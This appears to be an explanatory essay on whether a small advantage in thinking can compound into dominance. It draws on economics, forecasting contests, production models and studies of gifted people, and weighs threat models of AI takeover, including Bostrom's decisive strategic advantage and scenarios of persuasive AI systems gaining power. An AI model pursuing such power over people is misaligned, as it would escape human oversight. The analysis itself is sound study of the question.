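# Can a small advantage in thinking grow into dominance? Increasing returns, winner-take-all contests and the forces that close leads

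## What would it take for a small advantage in thinking to grow into dominance?

A cognitive edge is an advantage over rivals in the quality, speed or quantity of thinking. A chess player who reliably sees one move further than her opponent has one. So does a company whose engineers find faults faster than its competitors' engineers, or a state that can assign more competent analysts to a problem than its neighbour can. Economists, sociologists and military theorists have asked, in their own fields, whether a small advantage can grow until its holder controls most of what the rivals are competing for. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask the same about machines.

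Much of ordinary production suggests that a small advantage should rarely grow into dominance. In *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996), the economist W. Brian Arthur uses the example of coffee. A plantation that keeps expanding ends up on land less suited to coffee, so its costs rise and many growers go on sharing the market. Arthur's short statement *Increasing Returns* uses the example of Norwegian hydroelectricity. There are only so many good sites, and once power companies have used them, further hydro power costs more.

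But some contests end with one winner who began barely ahead. In the early 1980s three operating systems for personal computers were competing. CP/M came first and was well established by 1979. Apple's Macintosh system arrived later but was far easier to use. Microsoft had DOS and a deal, won in 1980, to supply the operating system for the IBM PC, a machine that Arthur calls a kludge. For a year or two nobody could tell which system would win. Then the growing number of DOS users attracted software developers, their software attracted more users, and DOS took most of the market, although computer professionals derided it. The case is slightly awkward as evidence for the power of intelligence, because the best product lost. It is evidence that a small lead can grow into dominance, which is a weaker claim than that a small advantage in thinking can.

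### Returns and convexity

Suppose two research groups work on similar problems, and one solves 105 a year while the other solves 100. Whether that 5% edge grows, shrinks or stays the same depends on how results change with effort and on whether results feed back into later effort.

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of an input adds less output than the one before. If the first kilogram of seed on a field yields a ton of grain, the second adds half a ton and the third a quarter, then three kilograms yield 1.75 tons rather than three. A farmer with more seed than her neighbour therefore gets a smaller advantage in grain than she had in seed.

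Increasing returns has two meanings, which writers mix up. In the narrow one, each further unit of input adds more than the one before. In the broader one, which is Arthur's, being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. His figures for Windows show how the first can lead to the second. The first disk cost Microsoft $50 million, because that included writing the program, and every later disk cost $3. The average cost is about $53 at a million copies and about $8 at ten million. A rival with equally good programmers but a tenth of the sales cannot match a price of $10 without losing money on each copy, so the larger seller can undercut the smaller one and grow larger still. *Increasing Returns* quotes the economist Alfred Marshall, who saw in 1890 that if several firms all have increasing returns, the market goes to "whatever firm first gets a good start".

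A relation is convex when each equal increase in input raises output by more than the last. Squaring is the simplest case. Inputs of 10, 11 and 12 give outputs of 100, 121 and 144, so the steps grow from 21 to 23. Under squaring, the research group's 5% edge becomes an output advantage of about 10%. If output followed the twentieth power of the input, an extreme figure chosen only for the arithmetic, the same 5% edge would make the better group's output 2.65 times as large.

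### A single magnification and a lead that feeds itself

Convexity alone produces one-off magnification, in which a small difference in ability leads to a large difference in results at a single moment but doesn't change ability itself. The better group produces more this year, then starts next year with the same 5% advantage.

Pay in the performing arts is the standard example. The economist Sherwin Rosen observed in 1981 that first-rank performers earn far more than second-rank ones, even though most listeners would struggle to hear more than a minor difference. The Minneapolis Fed's *perfectly competitive superstars*, which recounts Rosen's work, cites a year in which the members of U2 shared $69 million and those of Aerosmith shared $25 million. That ratio of almost three to one doesn't imply that U2 will be better the next year or that the ratio will widen.

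A lead is self-reinforcing when it grows faster the larger it gets, so even a tiny advantage can become large given enough time. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile set off fissions that released, on average, k new neutrons. While k was below one, the neutron level rose a little each time Fermi had the control rod drawn out, then settled. At k = 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the shutdown 28 minutes later. A surplus of six neutrons in ten thousand had produced fourteen doublings, a rise of roughly 16,000 times.

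Yudkowsky warns that he intends no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The comparison also needs care because the pile had no rival. If an identical pile had been started next door at the same moment, its reaction would also have grown 16,000-fold, and neither pile would have led the other. A small advantage grows into dominance only if the lead itself grows, which explosive growth alone does not ensure.

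### Reward, output and power

"Advantage" can mean at least three things, and one can grow without the others. Reward is the money or prestige that someone with an edge receives. Output is the work they get done, such as songs recorded, theorems proved or aircraft built. Power is the ability to decide outcomes that other people care about, even if they resist. U2's earnings were a larger reward, but they did not mean that the band had made almost three times as much music, and they gave it no control over Aerosmith.

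In business, a successful design may also bring its maker little reward. IBM let other companies clone its PC, and the design became the standard, but IBM ended up with what Arthur calls a small share of the spoils. High output does not necessarily bring power either. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary and discussion of one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) imagines an AI program whose copies together achieve more than the rest of humanity. If different parties control the copies, the program is not a single actor and has no strategic advantage. Grace adds that control of new technologies is usually scattered in this way.

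Bostrom calls the far end of the scale of power a decisive strategic advantage, which Grace summarizes as a superiority in technology and other respects great enough to give its holder "complete world domination". How much superiority that takes depends on the opposition. The EA Forum (2020) notes in its entry on the term that a technology that would have given its owner the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The definition concerns what an actor could do. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of competition over AI, similarly distinguishes the capacity for economic dominance from the political intent to exercise it.

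Most actual dominance falls well short of Bostrom's threshold. A firm can dominate a market, or an empire a continent, without being able to take over the world, so evidence about firms and empires bears only indirectly on his concept.

### The simplest equation for a lead

One line of mathematics captures the difference between a lead that grows and a lead that fades. Let g be the gap between leader and follower, and let it change at a rate proportional to its own size:

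dg/dt = a × g

The left side is how fast the gap is changing. The coefficient a is a rate per year, best thought of as the rate at which the lead makes itself grow minus the rate at which followers close it. If reinvestment widens a gap by 30% a year and imitation narrows it by 10%, a is +0.2; if the two figures are swapped, a is −0.2.

It helps to measure g as a log gap, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's. A log gap of zero means that the two are equal, 0.05 that the leader is about 5% ahead, 0.69 that it has twice as much, 1 that it has about 2.7 times as much, and 2.3 that it has ten times as much. Unlike subtraction, this measure gives the same gap for 105 against 100 as for 1,050 against 1,000, as it should if both sides have grown tenfold.

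The equation implies that the gap grows or shrinks exponentially from its starting value. A log gap of 0.05 reaches 1 in about 15 years if a = +0.2, but halves every three and a half years if a = −0.2.

| Year | Leader's multiple of the follower's level, a = +0.2 | Same, a = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.007 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 1.0025 |
| 20 | 15 | 1.001 |

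For the first five years, an observer with noisy data could hardly tell the two columns apart. The starting gap matters less than a. Doubling the gap to 0.10 brings the 2.7-fold lead forward by only three and a half years, whereas doubling a to 0.4 brings it forward by seven and a half. If a is negative, any starting gap shrinks. At a = −0.2, a leader with 2.7 times the follower's level has only a 5% lead after 15 years.

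One-off magnification can be measured on the same logarithmic scale. Raising a ratio to the twentieth power multiplies its logarithm by 20, so a sufficiently convex setting widens a log gap from 0.05 to 1 immediately, without feedback. Unlike a self-reinforcing gain, a one-off gain doesn't keep growing afterwards.

The equation can't be taken literally over long periods. If the first column is extended to year 25, the leader has more than 1,600 times the follower's level, but that figure mostly reflects the assumption that a stays constant. Sytsma, whose model also uses log gaps, notes that if followers catch up faster as the gap widens, a lead that would otherwise run away can stay finite, though very large.

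When copying closes a fixed share of a gap each month, it never closes the gap completely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes, in an illustrative scenario for two rival AI powers, that the spread of knowledge from the leader closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month. (The gap is a difference on an index of capability, not a logarithm, and the figure is an assumption fitted to the scenario rather than an estimate.) If the leader stood still and the follower advanced only by copying, half the gap would be gone in six and a half months, but each month's copying would close less of it than the last. In the scenario, the follower catches up because it also does its own research. Starting six months behind, it needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

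A lead can also be measured in time, by how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. This can mislead, because the same lead in time can mean a small or a large lead in level, which is how much more the leader has now. If a follower retraces the leader's path exactly six months later and both double their level every year, the leader always has about 1.4 times as much. If progress speeds up until both double every month, the same six months correspond to a factor of 64. Bostrom's worry about a fast transition in AI rests partly on this arithmetic, since, as Grace summarises it, a project that starts just behind the leader might still be far inferior at the moment that counts.

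### The snowball argument

With these pieces in place, the argument that a small cognitive edge can grow into dominance comes down to five premises.

1. The edge raises output.
2. The setting magnifies the gain, or feeds it back into a larger edge.
3. The holder can convert the gain into power.
4. The lead grows faster than rivals copy it.
5. Rivals do not combine to stop it.

The first premise fails wherever something other than thinking limits progress. A brilliant diagnosis does little for a patient if the hospital has run out of drugs, and the general case for diminishing returns to intelligence starts from situations like this. Whether the second premise holds depends on the setting rather than the thinker, so the same 5% edge may make no difference in coffee growing and a large one in software.

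In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the third premise. As quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he rejected the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. This objection does not affect the first two premises. Someone could accept that a cleverer actor produces vastly more and still deny that other people would have to obey it.

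Whether rivals can copy a leader's gains fast enough to keep up depends largely on how suddenly those gains arrive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to build artificial superintelligence, argues that advantage is relative, so if capability improves gradually, other states can run their own projects and keep rough military parity. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because followers can use the leader's models or steal them. Both papers reason about what rivals could do, so cases where somebody has measured the speed of copying are a better test of the fourth premise.

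A two-player equation leaves out the fifth premise. A leader with 2.7 times the level of a single rival holds 73% of the total, but only 21% against ten such rivals acting together. The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument against Bostrom in a guest passage in Grace's summary. He says a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. Rivals may also act before the lead has grown. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a state's leaders may turn to preventive action if they expect another state to gain a monopoly on strategic power through AI.

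Evidence from labour markets, firms, science, war, human evolution and European expansion has to be judged against each premise separately, because evidence for one premise often doesn't support the others. A singer's fortune, for example, is evidence for the second premise but has no bearing on the third. The premises are also not independent. A lead that grows quickly gives rivals less time to copy it or form a coalition against it, so faster growth makes both the fourth and fifth premises more likely to hold. The fourth premise is unnecessary if a small advantage produces a single irreversible victory. When one army destroys another and occupies its country, the loser may learn exactly how the winner did it but no longer have the means to copy it.

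## Why might extra intelligence buy less and less power?

How much a cognitive edge raises output depends on how much room for improvement a task has left, which Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls headroom. Tic-tac-toe has none, since the best human players already play it perfectly. Forks have little, because a handle with prongs already delivers perhaps 95% of what any fork could. Grace guesses that the tasks that matter for power have a lot of headroom, but she doesn't think this is obvious.

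Each increase in intelligence may add less power than the last, for four separate reasons. Learning may have a maximum efficiency, and people may already be close to it. Chance may limit what anyone can predict. Thinking needs physical things to work on. People may also grant power on grounds that have little to do with reasoning.

### A ceiling on learning

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* page summarises it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it has not met before. In March 2026 Chollet argued that if intelligence is a ratio at which experience turns into skill, it has an upper bound, and raising it is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower. Towell quotes this passage in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and argues against it.

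Suppose a chemist needs 100 experiments to work out how a new class of compounds behaves, and the best possible learner would need 80, because fewer would leave several explanations consistent with the results. A mind that needed 90 would close half the gap between the chemist and the best possible learner, but it would save only ten experiments. No mind could save more than 20. But if the best possible learner needed only two experiments, the chemist would be far from the limit, and Chollet's point would matter little in practice.

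Nobody has measured how far people are from the optimum. Towell identifies the optimum with Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every program that could have generated the evidence and favours the shorter ones. No computer can run it, so it is a poor yardstick. Even if people outscored machines on some test of learning, we still wouldn't know how far people are from the optimum.

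Chollet accepts that clever people fall a little short of the bound and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools. Towell replies that a notebook can hold 500 variables, but its owner can still relate only about seven of them at a time. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which handles the interactions along a whole protein chain at once. Biologists with supercomputers had worked on predicting those shapes for decades.

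Chollet could answer that AlphaFold learned from a large stock of known protein structures, so we can't infer anything about efficient learning from its success. That seems right. But a drug company wants the protein's shape however many examples the program needed, so we can infer rather little about power from a limit on efficient learning.

Copies and speed widen the gap between the two. A program that learned no more efficiently than a good researcher, but ran as 1,000 copies at ten times human speed, would do 10,000 researcher-years of thinking in a year. Grace treats this total as what matters. She writes that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems with the combined capability of a million present-day civilisations probably could.

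Computer scientists have shown that once a simple computing device passes a certain threshold, it can carry out any computation that any other device can, given enough time and memory. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman infer that beyond this threshold the resources of the whole system set the limit, rather than the sophistication of any one unit. They mean this to calm fears of a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's. But the condition of enough time and memory matters a great deal, and an actor with vastly more computing resources could be formidable without being a new kind of mind. Running more copies of an AI would also bring diminishing returns wherever the copies duplicated one another's work or had to wait for the same experiment.

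### Errors that no forecaster can remove

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that greater intelligence cannot remove all error from a forecast, because outcomes depend partly on chance. They call the error that remains after a forecaster has made the best use of every available fact "irreducible error". They believe trained people are already close to this limit in many real tasks, though not in chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

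The arithmetic of forecasting shows why gains shrink near the limit. The Brier score, a standard measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the best possible forecast is p and a forecaster gives f, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

For an election that the leading candidate has a 70% chance of winning, the first term is 0.21, and even a perfect forecaster can't lower it. A forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22. Halving her error from ten percentage points to five lowers her expected score by 0.0075, and halving it again lowers it by less than 0.002.

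Extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. Barak and Edelman argue that many large systems are chaotic, so past some horizon a sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb. If small errors in measuring the present double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days.

The prediction about geopolitics is now testable, because AI systems compete regularly with the best human forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. On questions drawn from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events, a system from the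 company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. The institute itself interprets the results as parity rather than superiority. Its human forecasts date from 2024, and it extrapolates from them statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that machines which keep improving are racing against a frozen baseline. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair.)

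Live contests avoid that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports matches between professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The bots' head-to-head score, where zero is a tie, rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Using more bots didn't help here, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

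In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He took that back in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) after seeing AI agents in five of the top ten places on the Cup's August leaderboard.

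The prediction has survived so far, though narrowly. Bots would match the best people if both had reached irreducible error, but also if the bots were still improving and happened to be passing the human level. They closed almost the whole gap in about a year, which fits the second explanation. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) offers some evidence for a ceiling, reporting that none of the 527 human and machine forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the market price they had received with the question. But a test that corrects for 527 comparisons can easily miss a small advantage. The case for a ceiling will be much stronger if the best bots stay level with the professionals for several more seasons while the underlying models keep improving.

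A program that only matches the accuracy of human forecasters can still be very valuable. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. A firm with an equally accurate program could ask about every supplier, competitor and court case it faces. A bigger uncertainty is whether the programs can make conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the open challenges. They matter more for power than ordinary forecasts because anyone choosing between plans needs to know what would follow from each.

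### Thinking needs something to work on

The hospital without drugs is a small case of a problem that Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model for the whole economy. They divide production into an intelligence input, I, which covers everything that someone could do remotely, and a physical input, P, which covers machines, materials and work that needs a body on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching therefore count as physical, however much thought they take. Output, Y, depends on both:

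Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ sets the importance of the physical input, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other. Kording and Marinescu's baseline has τ = 0.2 and ρ = −2/3.

If P and I both equal 1, Y is also 1. Suppose thinking (I) then increases tenfold while the physical input (P) stays the same. Ten to the power −2/3 is 0.215, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.172. Adding 0.2 for the physical input gives 0.372, and raising that to the power −1.5, which is 1/ρ, gives 4.4. Ten times the thinking therefore produces 4.4 times the output, and each further tenfold increase multiplies output by a much smaller factor.

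| Thinking (physical input fixed at 1) | Output if the inputs are complements, ρ = −2/3 | Output if they are substitutes, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 |
| No limit | 11.2 | No limit |

Saturation also shrinks leads. Suppose two countries have the same fixed physical input, and each doubles its thinking every year, but one is a year behind the other. When the leader has 2 units of thinking and the follower has 1, the leader produces 69% more. When they have 1,000 and 500, the leader produces only about 3% more, even though it is still a year ahead.

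The right-hand column shows how much the results depend on ρ, which nobody has measured directly for these two inputs. Kording and Marinescu take their value from estimates of how capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing. They chose τ to illustrate a pattern in wages. As τ rises from 0.10 to 0.35, the range they try, the ceiling on output falls from about 32 times the starting level to less than five times. Any negative ρ implies a ceiling, but the estimate of its height is close to a guess.

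Their historical evidence is suggestive at best. Information technology added no more than one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing became enormously cheaper. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time. Both facts are consistent with saturation, but also with firms being slow to reorganise around a new tool. The Danish figure also comes from much weaker AI than firms can buy now.

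The assumption easiest to challenge is that P, the physical input, stays fixed. At 1,000 units of thinking, doubling P would raise output from 10.5 to 20.4, so a leader with abundant thinking would have a strong reason to use it to design and build machines. Kording and Marinescu expect that to be slow. American capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and the average price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. The price of a given AI task, by contrast, has recently been halving about every six months. But the capital and robot figures show how fast people have expanded the physical economy, and an economy with far more engineering talent might expand it faster.

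### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that people who expect intelligence to bring power have often built power into their definition of intelligence. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract concepts, we would expect physicists to run the world, but they don't. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate.

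Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion, arguing that better reasoning helps engineers and scientists more than it helps chief executives. Others can judge an engineer's or scientist's work on its merits, but a chief executive's strategy may take years to prove itself, and chance events will have upset its more elaborate plans long before then. They imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They think the all-AI firm would have no great advantage, because both firms would have excellent engineers and neither could see far ahead. They add that societies don't choose leaders for their intellect (Swedish chief executives score lower on cognitive tests than Swedish doctors do), and that superior intelligence has limits as a means of persuasion, as when a person tries to talk a dog out of a bone.

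Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an average American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from knowledge that millions of other people accumulated and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. Someone twice as clever as everyone else would get a larger share of the technology everyone uses, rather than technology that was twice as good. The Manhattan Project still took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it.

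Grace also separates two claims. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to gain a larger share of it. The second is that whoever has more intelligence will eventually overtake a rival who starts with more money, allies and standing. She knows of no reason to believe the second. If only the first is true, increasing returns favour whoever is already in charge.

An AI could learn to win trust too. Patel concedes that whatever skills and drives make a successful politician could exist in a digital mind. A commenter on his essay argues that human talents are divided among people, so a physicist needs a politician's help, but an AI might combine both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Grace imagines AI systems that have no votes, property or pay but are so persuasive that people keep wanting to give them power. We can't rule this out from the record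 of human leaders, because that record covers only the narrow range of human ability and reflects what voters and boards happen to select for.

In Patel's account, intelligence can still matter a good deal for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, yet Patel thinks that having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. He expects AI to lead to automated firms that outcompete other firms in the ordinary way, not to a single system that outwits humanity.

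### Contests in which rank is enough

All four arguments concern how much more an actor can achieve by thinking better, but in a contest it may be enough to be slightly better than the opponent. Grace herself makes an exception for competitive tasks, where further improvement stays valuable as long as the other side keeps competing, although neither side ends up better off if both improve equally.

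A forecaster close to the limit of accuracy can still win a great deal of money from one who is slightly less accurate. Suppose each of 1,000 unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening. One trader knows this, and the other believes the chance is 60%. For each event, the better forecaster pays the other 65 cents for a contract that returns a dollar if the event happens. She gains five cents per contract on average, or $50 in total. Luck will typically move that total by about $15 either way, so she is almost certain to finish ahead. But she still has a 30% chance of losing on any single contract, so her edge is decisive only if her opponent keeps trading. A sensible opponent would notice his losses and stop, or start copying her prices.

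This limits what each argument can rule out. If Chollet is right, no mind will learn chemistry from a thousandth of the evidence that a good chemist needs, but a mind could still run experiments and analyze the results much faster than its rivals. Irreducible error means that no one can foresee every move in a decade of politics, but it doesn't limit progress in mathematics or software, where chance doesn't decide whether an answer is correct. Saturation means that thinking alone can't raise output without limit while the physical economy isn't growing, but it gives no reason to expect a leader to leave that economy as it is.

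The argument from authority undermines the third premise of the snowball argument, that greater intelligence leads to power. It works best against an AI system acting on its own behalf, which would start without legal rights or anyone's trust. It works much less well against a government or large company that gains a cognitive advantage, because people already obey it.

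## Does output rise faster than individual ability?

Someone who thinks 10% better than a colleague might get 10% more done, or twice as much, or hardly any more. If output rises faster than ability, a small cognitive edge produces a large gap in results without any feedback, which would be enough for the second premise of the snowball argument. A physicist and an economist have each proposed a model of how this could happen.

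### Eight hurdles and ten tasks

In 1957 William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, published a study of how many papers and patents individual researchers produced. Most produced few and a handful produced a great many. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, an ecologist's account of the study, lists eight hurdles between a scientist and a publication. She has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the revisions. Shockley proposed that her rate of publication is proportional to the product of her chances at each hurdle:

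output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

A scientist who is 10% better than average at all eight therefore produces 1.1⁸, or 2.14, times as much. If she is 50% better at each, she produces almost 26 times as much. Shockley concluded that it pays for managers to hire from the extreme top, because the best researcher might cost a laboratory 50% to 100% more than an average one but produce ten times as much.

Output rises this much only if the advantage extends to all eight hurdles. Someone who is 10% better only at finding problems publishes 10% more. If intelligence helps with three hurdles and temperament decides the other five, a 10% edge in intelligence gives 33% more output, not 114%. Readers of the ecologist's account also point out that collaborators can make up for each other's weaknesses, so a superb theorist who can't bear to revise a rejected paper may only need a patient co-author.

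*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models a product that has to pass through n tasks, where a mistake in any one can ruin it. The model is named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives her task on average. A q of 0.95 could mean that she does the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. If ten such workers each do one task, the product comes out sound 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), compared with 90% at q = 0.99. Workers who are 4% more reliable thus produce 51% more. With a hundred tasks, they produce about 62 times as much as the less reliable workers.

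These gains look less surprising if we count mistakes, because going from 0.95 to 0.99 means removing four out of every five. The gains also shrink as mistakes become rare. Removing nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes raises success on ten tasks only from 90% to 99%. And a firm can sometimes add an inspector instead of hiring a more reliable worker, since an inspector who catches four out of every five mistakes raises a worker's reliability from 0.95 to 0.99.

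In Kremer's model, output rises faster than individual ability mainly because able workers have able colleagues. Replacing one of ten 0.95 workers with a 0.99 worker raises the success rate only from 60% to 62%. The 0.99 worker is worth most to a firm where everyone else is equally careful, so those firms outbid the others for her, and similar workers end up together. The more careful teams also get more equipment because they waste less of it. Wages are then proportional to q to the power n/(1 − α), where n is the number of tasks and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. With ten tasks and α at one third, the exponent is 15, and the 0.99 worker earns about 86% more than the 0.95 worker.

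### What early test scores predict about research

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth follows Americans who did exceptionally well on the mathematics part of the SAT, a college entrance test, before they were 13. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) covers 1,586 of them, all in the top 1% for their age, over more than 25 years. Among people whose highest degree was at the same level, those with higher early scores were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. This is evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold. It doesn't show whether output rises more steeply at higher levels of ability, partly because it measures whether people had any patents or publications rather than how many.

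Comparisons further out in the tail give mixed evidence. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) traced 259 people who had scored in the top 0.01% as children. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, compared with about 1% of Americans, and 9% held patents. But only 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, report 4.1% for their two cohorts, which the Study had selected at the much looser top-1% standard. This comparison understates the value of the higher scores, because the top-1% cohorts had about ten more years to get tenure and many very able people prefer other jobs. Still, if success in research careers rose more and more steeply with childhood ability, we would expect a larger difference.

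The most detailed evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad fell between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11. Comparing participants from the same country and year, they found that each extra point went with these differences:

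| Later outcome | Change per extra point |
|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | +1 percentage point |
| Mathematics publications | +2.6% |
| Citations | +4.3% |
| Invited talk at the main world congress | +0.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | +0.03 percentage points |

A constant percentage gain per point compounds, so this relation is convex. At 2.6% a point, ten more points mean 29% more publications, and someone with full marks would have nearly three times as many publications and nearly six times as many citations as someone with none. However, only 22% of participants took a doctorate in mathematics, and many never published in the field. To keep those people in the analysis, Agarwal and Gaule take the logarithm of publications plus one. The average percentage change then combines two effects, more participants becoming mathematicians and mathematicians publishing more, so part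 of the apparent convexity may reflect who chose the career.

Medals themselves don't seem to help. Agarwal and Gaule compared people who narrowly made a medal with people who narrowly missed one and found no later difference. But participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications than participants from rich countries with the same score. That gap is about as large as the one associated with a difference of 13 Olympiad points, which is more than a standard deviation. We would expect this under Shockley's model if getting into a good university and getting a research salary are hurdles too.

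The gaps are largest for major prizes. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that an Olympiad gold medallist with a doctorate in mathematics is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a top-ten doctoral programme. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) extend the comparison to other sciences and find that about 3 in 100 mathematical Olympiad gold medallists win a major science prize, 60 times the rate for MIT alumni. In an earlier version (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), the figure was lower, at one in 56, compared with about one in 150 for silver medallists. In that version, mathematical Olympiad participants had won 82% of the prizes that went to participants in any of the five science Olympiads, and the team found no prize-winner from the biology Olympiad, which began only in 1990.

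Ratios like these don't require convex returns. Suppose research quality rises in a straight line with ability, plus some luck, and follows a bell curve in each of two groups. If one group is one standard deviation better on average, and the prize goes only to work four standard deviations above the weaker group's average, members of the stronger group are about 43 times as likely to win. A high threshold turns a modest difference in averages into a large difference in the chance of passing it. That matters to people competing for the prize, but the winners' mathematics may be only slightly better than that of the runners-up.

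### Earnings and chief executives

Sweden tested nearly all its young men for military service until 2010. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) links the results for 59,000 men to their later wages. Average cognitive ability rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University's announcement of the results (2023), the top 1% nevertheless earned twice as much as the next 2%, and ability did not explain differences in occupational prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament.

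Kording and Marinescu cite the plateau as evidence for diminishing returns to intelligence. But Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how clever people are at each level of pay, and returns to intelligence concern how much people earn at each level of cleverness. The two can look entirely different. Take 9,000 ordinary men and 1,000 bright ones, and suppose that a bright man is five times as likely to reach high pay and also five times as likely to reach top pay:

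| | Ordinary men | Bright men | Bright men's share of the pay group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pay | 180 (2%) | 100 (10%) | 36% |
| Top pay | 90 (1%) | 50 (5%) | 36% |

Average ability is the same in both pay groups, so a graph drawn the Swedish way shows a plateau, even though brightness has multiplied a man's chances by five. The plateau does suggest that something other than tested ability, which may be luck, decides who moves from high pay to top pay. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blogger's guide to the research, describes models by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which lucky people of moderate ability outnumber the most able at the very top.

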